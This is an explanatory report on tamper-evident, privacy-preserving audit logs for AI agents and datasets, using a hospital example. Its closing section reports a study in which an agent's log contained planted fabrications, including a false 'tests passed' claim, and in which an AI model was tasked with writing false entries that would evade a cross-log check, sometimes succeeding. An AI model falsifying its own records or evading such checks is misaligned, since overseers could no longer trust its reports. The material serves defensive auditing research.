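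People shown different versions of the hospital's log can discover the difference by comparing roots. The hospital cannot produce a consistency proof between the two versions, and its signatures on both roots would be strong evidence against it. In Certificate Transparency, independent monitors exchange the signed roots they have seen, in one case every five minutes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which uses a Merkle log for an AI system's memories, warns that the log alone does not guarantee that everyone sees the same version or the newest one.

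Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting their log at ten positions. The chain and the Merkle trees exposed none of the splits, because each branch was valid by itself, but comparison with the roots on the blockchain exposed all ten. A timestamp alone would not have exposed them, because a timestamping service will stamp any hash it receives, including the roots of two conflicting logs. Readers need one agreed place to look for the root, such as a page on the regulator's website.

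### Guessing what a plain hash hides

Storing only hashes of patient numbers would not keep the numbers secret. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so an attacker who obtained the log and computed a billion hashes a second could try them all in one second.

That speed is modest. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports a test in which one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate, it would hash every nine-digit number in about 0.04 seconds. The attacker need only do this once, because the same list of hashes works for every entry in the log. Even without guessing, anyone can see which entries concern the same patient, since the same number always gives the same hash.

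Longer texts are harder to guess but not always safe. An agent that writes from a template may produce messages in which only the name, date and test result vary, so an attacker who knows the template can try the likely combinations. Someone with a leaked summary can also hash it to confirm that it is genuine.

A keyed hash mixes one secret key into every hash, so outsiders cannot test guesses at a patient number. But the same patient number still gives the same value each time. And if one patient's data must be erased, the hospital cannot destroy the key without losing the ability to check everyone else's entries.

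### Keeping the content outside the log

Committing to each value with its own random salt solves both problems. For example, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses a fresh 32-byte salt for each item, and its published list contains only the commitments.

For the email of 4 March 2029, the hospital would write the time, the model version and the action in its log, followed by separate commitments to the patient number, the recipient and the message. It would keep the values and their salts in an ordinary database, where it could delete them. To check the recipient, an auditor would need only the recipient's name and its salt, so the patient number and the message would stay hidden.

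In May the patient asks for erasure, and the hospital decides it no longer needs the message in its audit trail. It deletes the message and its salt from the database. It does not touch the log, so every hash and anchored root remains valid. It can keep the patient number and its salt until September and then delete them in the same way.

| What an auditor can check | Before erasure | After erasing the message and its salt |
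|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed or removed log entries since the last anchor | Yes | Yes |
| The log records an email at 14:02 from version 7.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The email went to Dr Lind | Yes | Yes |
| The email concerned patient 448213 | Yes | Yes, until the hospital erases the number |
| The message said what the hospital claims | Yes | No |

The hospital has to destroy the salt as well as the message, because an attacker who had the salt could go back to guessing the message from the template. The hospital may lawfully keep other copies, such as the summary in the patient's medical file, but without the salt nobody can use the log to show that this was the text the agent sent.

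If the summary contained a dangerous mistake, the hospital could use the patient's erasure request as an excuse to destroy the proof. To guard against this, the hospital could give her a copy of the message and its salt before erasing them. She could then prove what the agent wrote, because the message and salt would match the commitment in the log. The hospital should also log the erasure, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, so that an auditor could notice if erasures clustered around complaints.

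Deletion is often difficult because data can remain in caches, logs and backups after someone deletes the main copy. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations of the right to erasure that regulators found in the GDPR's first five years, about one every nine days. It also notes that Google allows itself up to 180 days to erase every copy of data deleted from its cloud service. A hospital that backs up its salts would have to delete them from the backups too.

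### Destroying the key instead

The hospital could instead keep encrypted content and destroy the key when it has to erase something. This is the usual form of cryptographic erasure. Its main advantage is that destroying the only key also makes encrypted copies unreadable, including those already in backups or sent to an auditor. The hospital still has to make sure nobody has copied the key.

Encryption leaves the organisation under audit in control. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* points out that whoever holds the key can read the data, and for an audit log the keyholder is usually the party whose behaviour is in question. That party may also employ the people who misuse patient data.

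aiAuthZ encrypts messages, tool inputs and results under a master key that the gateway holds. When entries pass their retention period, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the rows as redacted and adds a new entry recording that it has done so. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", although the software deletes the encrypted data and keeps the key. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted data itself. Checking a request and logging the decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's tests, while the language models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond.

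Kodathala describes the fingerprint that remains after erasure as the message's SHA-256 hash and mentions no salt. Without a salt, someone could recover a short or predictable message by hashing guesses until one matches, even though the paper says that erased content becomes unrecoverable. A random salt for each message, deleted along with the encrypted content, would fix this.

aiAuthZ also has a limit that matters in disputes. Users sign their requests with a secret key, and the gateway holds a copy of it. The gateway's operator could therefore create a valid signature on a request that the user never made. Kodathala accepts that the records can convince the operator but not an outside judge who distrusts the operator, and suggests ordinary digital signatures for such cases.

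Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry under its own key. A master secret generates a key for each batch of entries, and the batch key generates a key for each entry:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same input. This arrangement is good for audits because an auditor investigating three emails out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those emails. But a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

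The same arrangement makes erasure difficult. Deleting one entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can generate the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. By the same logic, the hospital would also have to deal with the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key. To erase one patient's email, it might need to re-encrypt the other 99 entries in the batch. The log also keeps a hash of each entry's content. The paper again doesn't mention a salt, so someone could still guess predictable content and check it against the hash after the keys are gone.

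The full system is fast enough to be practical. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. One entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds or longer, because the software had to prepare a root for the blockchain.

Kodathala writes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist, but does not discuss whether a regulator would accept the data that remains. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person. They present erasure as an operational mechanism and do not claim that it is legally sufficient.

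Independent random keys avoid the problem of regenerated keys. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, has an experimental command that destroys one person's key and issues a receipt. But the command does not cover media files, very large files or some ways of capturing data. If a lawyer orders any evidence preserved, the software postpones every erasure, even for unrelated people, until the order ends. An earlier version of its erasure commands reported success without doing anything. The hospital should therefore try to read the data after erasing it rather than rely on the receipt.

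### What European regulators say

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July, give the most detailed official view of these techniques. Part of the guidelines does not cover logs that one organisation generates and controls for itself, such as the hospital's. The board adds that its protective measures could still be useful for any blockchain that holds personal data, and that a single organisation must assess whether it needs a blockchain.

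Encrypted personal data is still personal data. Deleting the key makes the data unintelligible only if nobody has leaked the key, and only until someone breaks the encryption. The guidelines warn that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become outdated if the data stays on a blockchain indefinitely. Medical information can remain sensitive for a lifetime, so the hospital has good reason not to give encrypted messages to outsiders merely because it intends to destroy the key later.

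A salted or keyed hash also counts as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, if the salt or key was random, long enough and never leaked. The EDPB says plain hashes generally do not give enough protection on a public blockchain.

It is most positive about commitments that are "perfectly hiding". After the organisation deletes the data and the secret that opens the commitment, nobody can recover the data or even recognise it. Salted SHA-256 does not quite meet this standard, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt and rule out some messages. A Pedersen commitment does meet it. It has the form

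C = gᵐ · hʳ

where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group, m is the message or its hash written as a number, and r is a random secret. For every other possible m there is exactly one r that gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about which m is the real one. The disadvantage is that binding becomes more fragile. Anyone who worked out which power of g equals h could open C as a different message, and a large quantum computer could do that. For most hospital logs, a salted hash is probably the better choice, since it is simpler and should stay binding for longer.

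In its guidelines, the EDPB accepts that removing data from a blockchain may be technically impracticable, but says this does not excuse an organisation from the GDPR. When someone makes a valid erasure request, the organisation must be able to make the remaining data anonymous. This requires that the data on the chain not identify the person directly, and that the organisation erase any data held outside the chain that would identify her indirectly. The EDPB describes the result as a transaction that has "lost all its semantics" but can still be used to verify the rest of the chain. The hospital's entry would reach that state only after the hospital had erased the patient number and the recipient as well as the message. An organisation that has not planned for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain.

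The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. Section 4.2 recommends a keyed hash or a commitment for proving that data exists, while section 5.2 advises against putting "hashed data" on a blockchain because it is difficult to erase. Section 5.2 may refer only to hashes that can still be linked to a person, but the text does not specify this. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB declined to recognise specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

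The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final version for not making clear when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The question became more important after the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025 that data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it, but not for a recipient that cannot. An auditor who holds only the hospital's commitments might therefore not be holding personal data, even though the hospital is, but the guidelines do not settle this.

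### What the log still reveals

Commitments hide the values in a log, but not when the agent acted or how often. Agent Flight Recorder leaves the time, the tool's name and the recorder's identity readable. Suppose a hospital's small clinic discharges one patient on a Sunday afternoon. A neighbour who saw her come home could find her entry in the log, and if the tool's name included the clinic's, the entry might reveal her diagnosis. The hospital could record only the date and use sequence numbers to preserve the order. But investigators often need exact times, for example to tell whether an email went out before or after a doctor corrected the chart.

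The size of encrypted content can also reveal information. AES-GCM, the cipher in aiAuthZ, produces output as long as the original text plus a small fixed addition. If the hospital's HIV summaries usually run to 400 words and its other summaries to 150, someone could guess the diagnosis from the length. The hospital can prevent this by padding every message to the same length, which takes extra storage. Commitments are always 32 bytes long, so their size reveals nothing about the content, but a log that lists message sizes beside them still does.

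Identifiers are harder to handle. The EDPB says that user identifiers and other metadata can be personal data, and that retention limits apply to them as well as to the content. If the hospital replaced each patient number with a permanent code, a reader could follow one patient through every entry and might recognise her from the pattern of dates and doctors. A fresh salt for each entry prevents this, because the same patient number produces a different commitment each time. But then the hospital cannot find her entries from the log alone when she asks for erasure. It needs a separate index from patients to entries, which is also sensitive and must also be erased.

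Even the record of an erasure can identify someone. If a patient complains publicly on Monday and the log shows that the hospital erased the content of entry 5,310 on Tuesday, a reader can guess that the entry was hers. The hospital could hide the connection by erasing entries in monthly batches, but the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which limits how long the hospital can wait.

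## Signatures that survive redaction

Suppose the hospital's research ethics board reviews the million notes before training begins and signs a one-page record of the collection. Two years later, an auditor asks for proof that the hospital left out patients who had refused research use. The page contains that proof, but it also lists the clinics that supplied the notes, the filtering rules and the employee who prepared the data. If the hospital blacks out the employee's name, the board's signature no longer matches, because an ordinary signature covers every character. The hospital has to show the whole page or lose the proof that the board signed it.

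Signing each line separately would not solve this. The hospital could take the line about refusals from one version of the record and the number of notes from another, and every signature would still be valid. It could also drop a line without anyone noticing.

A redactable signature covers the whole record but stays valid after the holder removes permitted parts. With one, a student could show an employer the grades on a signed transcript but not the date of birth. *Content Extraction Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, 2002) described an early version. Johnson, Molnar and colleagues (2002) treated redactable signatures as one kind of homomorphic signature, which lets anyone turn a signature on one document into a valid signature on a related document without the signer's private key.

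### A dataset record with three hidden fields

The simplest scheme needs only salted commitments, a Merkle tree and an ordinary signature. The board's record has eight fields. For each field, the board picks a fresh salt rᵢ and computes

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ i ‖ valueᵢ)

where i is the field's number, which stops anyone from passing off one field as another. The board then combines the eight commitments into a Merkle root and signs it:

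R = H(H(H(c₁, c₂), H(c₃, c₄)), H(H(c₅, c₆), H(c₇, c₈)))

s = Sign(private key, R)

The hospital receives all the values, all the salts and the signature s. To hide a field from the auditor, it sends the field's commitment but not its value or salt.

| No. | Field | Value the board signed | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset version | notes-v4 | Value and salt |
| 2 | Number of notes | 1,000,000 | Value and salt |
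| 3 | Years covered | 2015 to 2026 | Value and salt |
| 4 | Patients who refused | All removed, 8 January 2027 | Value and salt |
| 5 | Merkle root of the notes | 7be1… | Value and salt |
| 6 | Clinics that supplied notes | A list that includes the HIV clinic | c₆ |
| 7 | Filtering rules | Two pages of rules | c₇ |
| 8 | Employee who prepared the data | A name | c₈ |

The auditor computes c₁ to c₅ from the values and salts, adds the three commitments from the hospital, and works out R. She then checks s against R with the board's public key. If the hospital had changed "1,000,000" to "900,000", c₂ would be different, so R would be too, and the signature check would fail. The hospital doesn't need the board's help to hide a field, and it can show a different selection of fields to the next auditor.

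With 16-byte salts and a 64-byte signature, the proof adds 240 bytes to the five values. The hospital could save 32 of those bytes by sending H(c₇, c₈) instead of c₇ and c₈. The tree saves much more on long records.

### Unforgeability, privacy and transparency

Cryptographers define the security of these schemes through games against an attacker. In the game for **unforgeability**, the attacker can request signatures on any records, and redacted versions of them. He wins if he produces a valid record that he neither received nor could have made by a permitted removal. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. To win against the board's scheme, he would have to forge an ordinary signature or find two inputs with the same hash.

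**Privacy** means that a reader learns nothing about the removed fields from what remains of the signature. In the usual security game, the attacker chooses two records that differ only in the fields to be hidden, receives a redacted version of one, and guesses which record it came from. The attacker should do no better than chance. The salts provide this protection.

**Transparency** means that a reader can't tell whether anyone has removed anything. The name is confusing, because an auditor would normally call that opaque. ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2021), an international standard on redacting signed data, uses the clearer term "undetectability". It requires unforgeability and privacy, but undetectable and detectable redaction are both optional. Redaction in the board's scheme is detectable, because the auditor can see three commitments without values.

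An auditor usually wants redactions to be visible. Suppose the record had another field, "Known problems", where the board noted that the hospital had missed 4,000 notes from patients who refused. If removal left no trace, the hospital could delete this field and show the auditor a record that looked complete. A visible gap lets her ask what is missing and reject the record if the answer isn't good enough.

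Undetectable redaction is more useful to individuals. If a patient showed an employer a signed vaccination record with a visible gap that other patients' records didn't have, the employer might guess that she was hiding a diagnosis.

### Fields that must stay

The board can also forbid the removal of certain fields. One way is to sign the root together with a list of compulsory fields:

s = Sign(private key, R ‖ "2, 4, 5")

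The auditor's software rejects any version in which field 2, 4 or 5 is missing. The hospital can't shorten the list without invalidating the signature. The ISO/IEC standard calls the removals a signer allows "admissible changes", and any other change must invalidate the signature.

A signer can also control who removes fields. *A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (2022) describes a design in which the signer appoints several people to decide on redactions, and a field is removed only if enough of them choose to remove it. A hospital could use this to require two of its three privacy officers to agree before anyone hides a field from an auditor.

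### Signatures that allow edits

Sanitizable signatures go further and let an appointed person, the sanitizer, replace the contents of certain fields. For example, the board could let the hospital's privacy officer change an employee's name to "Employee A".

Many of these schemes use a chameleon hash, for which one person holds a secret that makes it possible to find a second input with the same hash. The Pedersen commitment C = gᵐ · hʳ can serve as one if the sanitizer knows the number x for which h = gˣ. The sanitizer can then replace m with any m′ by computing

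r′ = r + (m − m′) / x

(The calculation is done modulo the size of the group.) The new pair gives the same C, so the board's signature remains valid.

Editable fields are convenient for replacing names, but using them for facts is dangerous. If the board marked field 4 as editable, the hospital could change "not removed" to "all removed" and the signature would still be valid. Some schemes also hide whether an edit took place. For an audit trail, removal is usually safer, since a missing value can't be mistaken for something the signer wrote.

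### SD-JWT

The SD-JWT standard by Fett and colleagues, published in November 2025, works much like the board's scheme but without the tree. The issuer hashes each hideable field together with a salt and the field's name, shuffles the hashes, and signs the list. Fields that must always be visible stay in the signed document as ordinary text. The standard forbids issuers from hiding behind a hash any field that readers need to judge whether the document is valid, such as the expiry date.

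Because the hash also covers the field's name, a reader can't tell which fields are missing. Issuers may also add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that don't correspond to any field, to disguise how many fields there are. Both features protect people who show personal credentials, but they make an audit harder. An auditor who finds three unexplained hashes can't tell whether they hide the hospital's filtering rules or are just decoys. For dataset records, the board could avoid decoys and publish a fixed template of the fields.

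Anyone who receives an SD-JWT can remove more fields before passing it on. The auditor could forward the hospital's record to a regulator without field 4, and the board's signature would still be valid. Key binding, an optional feature, prevents this if the regulator requires it. The hospital signs the intended recipient's identity and a hash of the selected fields, so a recipient can't alter the selection or reuse it elsewhere.

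The standard also advises readers not to keep the signed document or the revealed values after checking them, because a leaked record is more damaging if anyone can verify that it is genuine. It makes an exception for strong requirements such as legal audits. An auditor may often be able to keep only the result of the check and the few values needed for the audit report.

### BBS signatures

Redacted copies of the same record can still be linked. Suppose the hospital gives a patient a signed record of her consent to research. She shows her date of birth to one research group and her postcode to another. With SD-JWT, both groups receive the same signature and list of hashes. If they compare files, they can tell that both records belong to the same person, and her date of birth and postcode together may be enough to identify her.

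Fett and colleagues suggest that the hospital issue a batch of copies, each with fresh salts and keys, so that she can use a different one each time. This stops the two research groups from linking their copies, but the hospital can still recognise any copy that a group sends back, because it issued them all.

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, solve both problems. In simplified form, the signer turns eight fields into numbers m₁ to m₈ and combines them with public group elements:

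B = P · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · … · h₈^m₈

The signature is a random number e together with

A = B^(1/(x + e))

where x is the signer's private key. The patient never shows A or e to anyone. She instead produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid signature on a record containing the revealed fields but reveals nothing else about the record. She uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs from the same record look unrelated, even to the hospital that signed it.

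The signature takes 80 bytes on the recommended elliptic curve, however many fields it covers. A proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field, so a proof that hides three fields takes 368 bytes.

This protection covers only the proof itself. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reader also learns how many fields the record has and the positions of the ones revealed. It recommends padding all records to the same length and keeping the fields in a fixed order. A patient can still be traced if she reveals her email address twice, or if her hospital used a separate signing key for a handful of people.

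A large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, but it couldn't uncover the hidden fields in old proofs. Forgery matters for records that an organisation must keep for ten years, such as the AI Act's technical documentation. The board's simple scheme can use any kind of signature, including one designed to resist quantum computers.

An auditor may want proofs to be linkable. If she receives ten anonymous proofs of consent, she needs to know whether they came from ten patients or from one patient's record used ten times. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) propose an extension in *BBS per Verifier Linkability* for anyone who needs to track the proofs they receive. Another draft extension, from the IRTF, an internet research body, lets the holder commit to a hidden field and then prove facts about it, for instance that a number lies within a range.

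BBS is less mature than SD-JWT and was still a draft in June 2026. The web standards body W3C has a specification for using BBS in digital credentials, but in April 2025 it still needed at least two independent implementations of each feature. W3C credentials can also use SD-JWT, which is a finished standard, so an organisation that doesn't need unlinkable proofs can choose that instead.

ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2024), a detailed international standard for redactable signatures, specifies six schemes. One can be built from any signature scheme and hash function, and another comes from Steinfeld and colleagues' original work.

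### Redaction in C2PA

C2PA is a standard for recording where images, videos and other files come from, including whether someone made them with AI. Each program that creates or edits a file can attach a signed manifest, which contains statements called assertions, such as the camera's location or a list of edits.

Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction*, a guide to open-source software for the standard, explains how a later editor can remove an assertion from an earlier manifest. The software replaces the assertion with zeros, so readers can tell deliberate removal from damage. The editor then signs a new manifest that lists the removal and should give a reason, such as personal information or a trade secret. Nobody may remove the list of edits or the hashes that tie a manifest to its file, and a manifest can't redact its own assertions.

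This is a good model for audit trails because readers can see where something was removed, who removed it and the reason given. But the reason is only the editor's own statement, and an editor could describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, a signed claim lists the hash of each assertion, so the hash remains after an assertion is removed. If a removed location's assertion had no salt, someone could guess the location by hashing possible assertions and comparing the results with the listed hash.

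### Few uses in AI so far

Redactable signatures seem to be rare in work on AI datasets and logs. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) comes close with a log of how researchers used AI on a scientific paper. To keep the log anonymous during peer review, the researchers replace prompts and responses with hashes and delete timestamps, file paths and machine names. Someone who later receives a prompt can check it against its hash. A redactable signature would add proof that the remaining entries came from the original log and that the researchers had deleted only what the signer allowed.

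*RedAct* (2026) deals with a company that wants to publish its agent's traces without letting competitors copy the agent's skills. It includes a ten-point scale for how useful a redacted trace remains to an auditor. At 9 or 10, a reader can find a problem in any step. At 5 or 6, they can tell roughly what the agent did but can't locate a specific error, and at 2 or below the trace is no more useful than the final answer alone. A signature can't improve this score, since a log with 95 per cent of its content removed could have a valid signature and still be useless for investigating an accident.

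*Aegon* (2026) combines signed licences with a Merkle-tree log of transactions, which may eventually give publishers who license their work to AI companies records they can check. It is so far only a design, and it does not resolve how to make the records complete or how to prevent the misuse of content for training.

There are likely few applications partly because redactable signatures are most useful when the signer and the holder are different organisations, but AI developers usually write and sign their own logs. If the hospital held the signing key, it could sign a new record without an embarrassing field instead of redacting the old one. The rules on removal restrict the hospital only if an outsider such as the ethics board signs the record, or if the hospital has already given the original root to someone else.

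### Misleading, revealing and false records

A holder can mislead a reader by leaving out true information. Suppose field 4 contained "All removed" and a separate field contained "except notes from before 2019". The hospital could show the first and hide the second. The board can prevent this by putting a claim and its exceptions in the same field, or by making both fields compulsory.

Software can make omissions harder to notice. In SD-JWT, the signer can make any item in a list hideable, and the reader's software drops hidden items from its output. If the board signed three test results, "passed, failed, passed", and the hospital hid the middle one, the auditor's program would show "passed, passed". The signed document still contains a hash in place of the hidden result, so she would need to check the document as well as her program's output.

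The fields left visible may still identify someone. ISO/IEC's standard notes that redaction removes only the information inside a field, so a reader may be able to work it out from other fields or other sources. If the hospital had a signed record for each note, hiding the patient's name would do little to protect a 103-year-old whose age and village doctor remained visible. Even the signer's name can reveal a diagnosis. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute that issues only cancer registry records, so anyone who holds one is presumably a patient.

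A signature also can't show that the record was true when the board signed it. The board may have relied on the hospital's own count of the notes, or an intruder may have taken over the board's signing software. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that an attacker who compromises the software that signs images could forge a signature on any image. The board could reduce the risk of signing a false record by drawing its own random sample of notes, checking them against the root in field 5, and comparing the patients' names with the list of refusals.

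## Recording what agents do without storing what they handle

Software writes an agent's log while the agent works, so nobody can review it in advance the way an ethics board can read a dataset record before signing it. To write one discharge email, the hospital's agent might read the patient's chart and a letter from her sister, who has never used the system and probably doesn't know it exists. The agent might then reason about both and draft two versions before sending one. A log of that task could hold the doctor's request, the reasoning, everything the agent read, including the letter, and the final message.

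Agents often affect people who never asked for their help. Shi and DiFranzo give the examples of an agent that cancels another passenger's travel and one that sends a message in an employee's name. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only one clearly described a way for users or affected people to challenge what an agent had done.

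### What an investigator needs

To explain why an agent sent a wrong email, an investigator needs a record of the prompts, outside material and reasoning that Ezell and colleagues list. The record also has to include each tool's settings and results, the plans the agent rejected, and the retrieved text that influenced its decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds the purpose of the task, the chain of people and agents who passed on permission, and the rule that allowed the action.

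| What to record | Example from the hospital | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Task and who gave it | Dr Novak asks for a discharge summary | Patient, staff |
| Permission | Dr Novak's approval, its limits, and the rule that allowed the email | Staff |
| Material the agent read | The chart and the sister's letter | Patient, relatives |
| Reasoning | The plan, the rejected draft, and the text behind each decision | Patient, relatives, developer |
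| Tool call | "Send email", with recipient, subject and attachments | Patient, Dr Lind |
| Result | Delivered at 14:02 | Patient, Dr Lind |

A log with too few fields protects privacy but may lack the information an investigator needs. Zhao and colleagues examined a draft internet standard for agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for audit records. The list includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. The hospital could meet that minimum with a log showing that the agent sent an email, but not to whom.

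### Three tiers of fields

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes field-tier minimisation, a way to keep most private details out of the log. Before the agent acts, its software asks a separate program, the mediator, for permission. The mediator applies the organisation's rules and writes its decision in a log that nobody can edit. The rules rarely need identifying details. For example, a hospital's rule about sending email outside the organisation depends only on the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

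The system's designers therefore sort the fields of each type of action into three tiers:

- **Policy** fields pass to the mediator whole, because rules use them and they don't identify a person or record.
- **Derived** fields pass only as a projection, which is a less revealing value calculated from the original.
- **Payload** fields never leave the agent's own software, because no rule needs them.

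The paper's worked example is also a discharge email. With the hospital's details, it looks like this:

| Field | Original value | Tier | What the mediator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Eva.Lind@Northgate.example | Derived | northgate.example |
| Subject | Patient 448213 discharge summary | Payload | Nothing |
| Size of the body | 2,048 bytes | Policy | 2,048 bytes |
| Attachments | Hashes of two files | Derived | The number 2 |

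Sorting whole actions as sensitive or harmless would be much cruder. If the designers marked all emails as sensitive, the hospital couldn't have a rule about recipients, but if they marked them as harmless, the subject line would pass too.

The software drops any field that nobody has classified. A forgotten field therefore doesn't leak, but it causes a rule not to match, which the hospital can notice and fix. Of the 19 fields the designers classified across five types of action in their own rules, eleven pass whole, six pass as projections, and two never leave. A hospital's numbers could be quite different, and the system has so far run only in a few private pilots.

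A projection can still reveal a lot. If Dr Lind is the only doctor at Northgate, the domain identifies her. If Northgate treats only HIV, the domain also reveals the patient's diagnosis. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with agents that call outside services, since the name of a specialist medical service can itself be sensitive. It offers no solution, because a rule about which services an agent may use can't be applied without knowing which service the agent is using.

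The domain can also reveal too little. At a practice with 50 doctors, it wouldn't show whether the email went to the right one. A yes-or-no projection would be better in both cases. The designers use one for payments, which discloses to the mediator only whether the payee is on an approved list. The hospital could disclose only whether the recipient matches the referring doctor in the patient's chart.

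### Why the hash comes first

Before it removes anything, the agent's software computes a hash of all the original fields:

parameter hash = SHA-256(JCS(all parameters))

JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same values always produce the same bytes. The log stores this hash beside the mediator's decision. If the hospital later gives an auditor the original fields, she can recompute the hash and confirm that they match the entry, including the subject line that the mediator never saw.

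The order matters because the hospital will sometimes change its disclosure rules. Suppose it passes the number of attachments to the mediator in March but stops in June. If the hash covered only what the mediator received, it would cover three values in March and two in June, and an auditor would need to know which rules applied on each date to check an entry. Because the hash covers the original fields, the same check works for both months. This also let the designers add minimisation to a log that already had entries without invalidating any of them.

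The hash may cover less than an auditor expects. In the worked example, the parameters include the size of the email's body but not its text, so an auditor can't use the hash to verify the text. The hospital could fix this by adding a salted hash of the body to the parameters.

### What guessing could reveal

The formula contains no salt, so an attacker can test guesses against the parameter hash. Suppose the hospital's agent sends an email without attachments, and the attacker has both the log and the values that the mediator received. He knows the domain, the size of the body and the hospital's usual subject line. He still has to guess the six-digit patient number and which of Northgate's 50 doctors received the email. That gives 50 million combinations, which one gaming graphics card could test in well under a second. A match would reveal the patient's number and her doctor's email address.

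The log also records the total size of the parameters, so the attacker could skip combinations of the wrong length.

Attachments may prevent this by accident. The parameters include a hash of each attached file, and if one file is a discharge summary that the attacker can't predict, its hash works like a salt. A standard leaflet wouldn't give this protection, because the attacker could get a copy and hash it.

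The hospital shouldn't rely on this. It could add a random salt to the parameters as an extra payload field. The salt would be hashed with the parameters but would never leave the hospital's software, and the rest of the design could stay the same.

### A projection that kept the patient number

The designers' first projection for file locations replaced any part of the path that looked like an identifier, such as a string of digits, with a placeholder and kept the rest. When they tried it on a sample record named "patient-record-778812", it left the name unchanged because the name wasn't made up entirely of digits.

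A test caught the leak because it searched the software's whole output for the patient number. A test that checked only the format of the expected field might have missed it. The designers now remove the last part of every path, whatever it contains. The mediator therefore no longer sees file names, so the hospital could let an agent read files in a certain folder but couldn't limit it to spreadsheets. The paper recommends dropping a whole component instead of trying to clean it, since cleaning works only if someone has thought of every possible format.

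Changes to the tiers can cause leaks too. If an administrator moved the subject line from payload to policy, every later email would send a patient number to the mediator. The mediator wouldn't reject anything, so nobody would be warned. An organisation can guard against this by setting a limit in its own software that blocks chosen fields whatever the central settings allow. The limit is off by default, and a hospital would have good reason to turn it on.

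### Trust in the hospital's own software

The mediator can't check the parameter hash because it has no access to the original fields. If the hospital's software hashed a different subject line, the log would contain a valid entry about an email that never existed.

The design limits some other false statements. The mediator records which definition of an action applied, so the hospital's software can't misreport it. The software reports a hash of the tier rules it used, and the mediator compares this with its own copy, so an outdated set of rules produces a visible mismatch in the log.

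For the parameter hash, the designers rely on weaker protections. The software must identify itself with a credential tied to the machine it runs on, and the hospital can keep its original fields and recompute the hash. The designers also argue that a customer, such as the hospital, who forged a hash would be forging evidence about itself. This won't reassure a patient, because the hospital is the party under audit and might benefit from false evidence. The design mainly protects against someone who changes the log after the mediator writes it.

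A zero-knowledge proof could show that the values the mediator received came from the hashed fields. The designers haven't built one. Proving operations on text takes a lot of computation, and the agent must wait for the mediator's answer before acting. Even with such a proof, the agent could describe one email to the mediator and send another, or send an email without asking.

### What a signed log cannot show

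Financial auditors ask separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Zhao and colleagues apply the same distinction to agents. They prove that an auditor can't confirm compliance from the operator's records alone. This remains true if the operator sends the log's latest root to an outsider such as a regulator. If the agent sends three emails and its operator records two, the regulator receives a valid root that covers only those two. Unless another record shows a violation, the auditor should return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the question.

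The proof applies only if a forbidden action could happen without leaving a trace in any independent record. If every external email must pass through a gateway that the agent's operator doesn't control, and the gateway's log is complete, the missing email will appear there. The auditor can match each delivery with a permission and may be able to confirm the hospital's claim. But if the agent can also send mail through a web browser, the gateway's log may miss it, and the auditor again can't confirm the claim.

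### The 28 false records

Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's software introduce 28 omissions and fabrications into the agent's log. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, but a second log that the researchers kept outside the software exposed all 28.

The second log, kept outside the agent, recorded every request and reply that passed between the agent's software and the model, using a program placed between them. The test environment added a record of every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the two logs, counting anything missing from the agent's log as an omission and anything found only there as a fabrication. In one run, the agent's log ended with a report that the tests had passed, but the outside log contained no such message from the model.

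This was the easiest of the researchers' tests, because they knew in advance what was false. They made it harder by giving an AI model the comparison rules and asking it to add false text that would escape detection. The check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but it accepted all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because the model had written that sentence once. The researchers changed one line so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

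Reading records carefully was a poor substitute for comparing them with a second log. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records and showed them to people and AI models. The human panel spotted 37 per cent of the altered records. One model flagged 85 per cent of them as false, but it also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered records.

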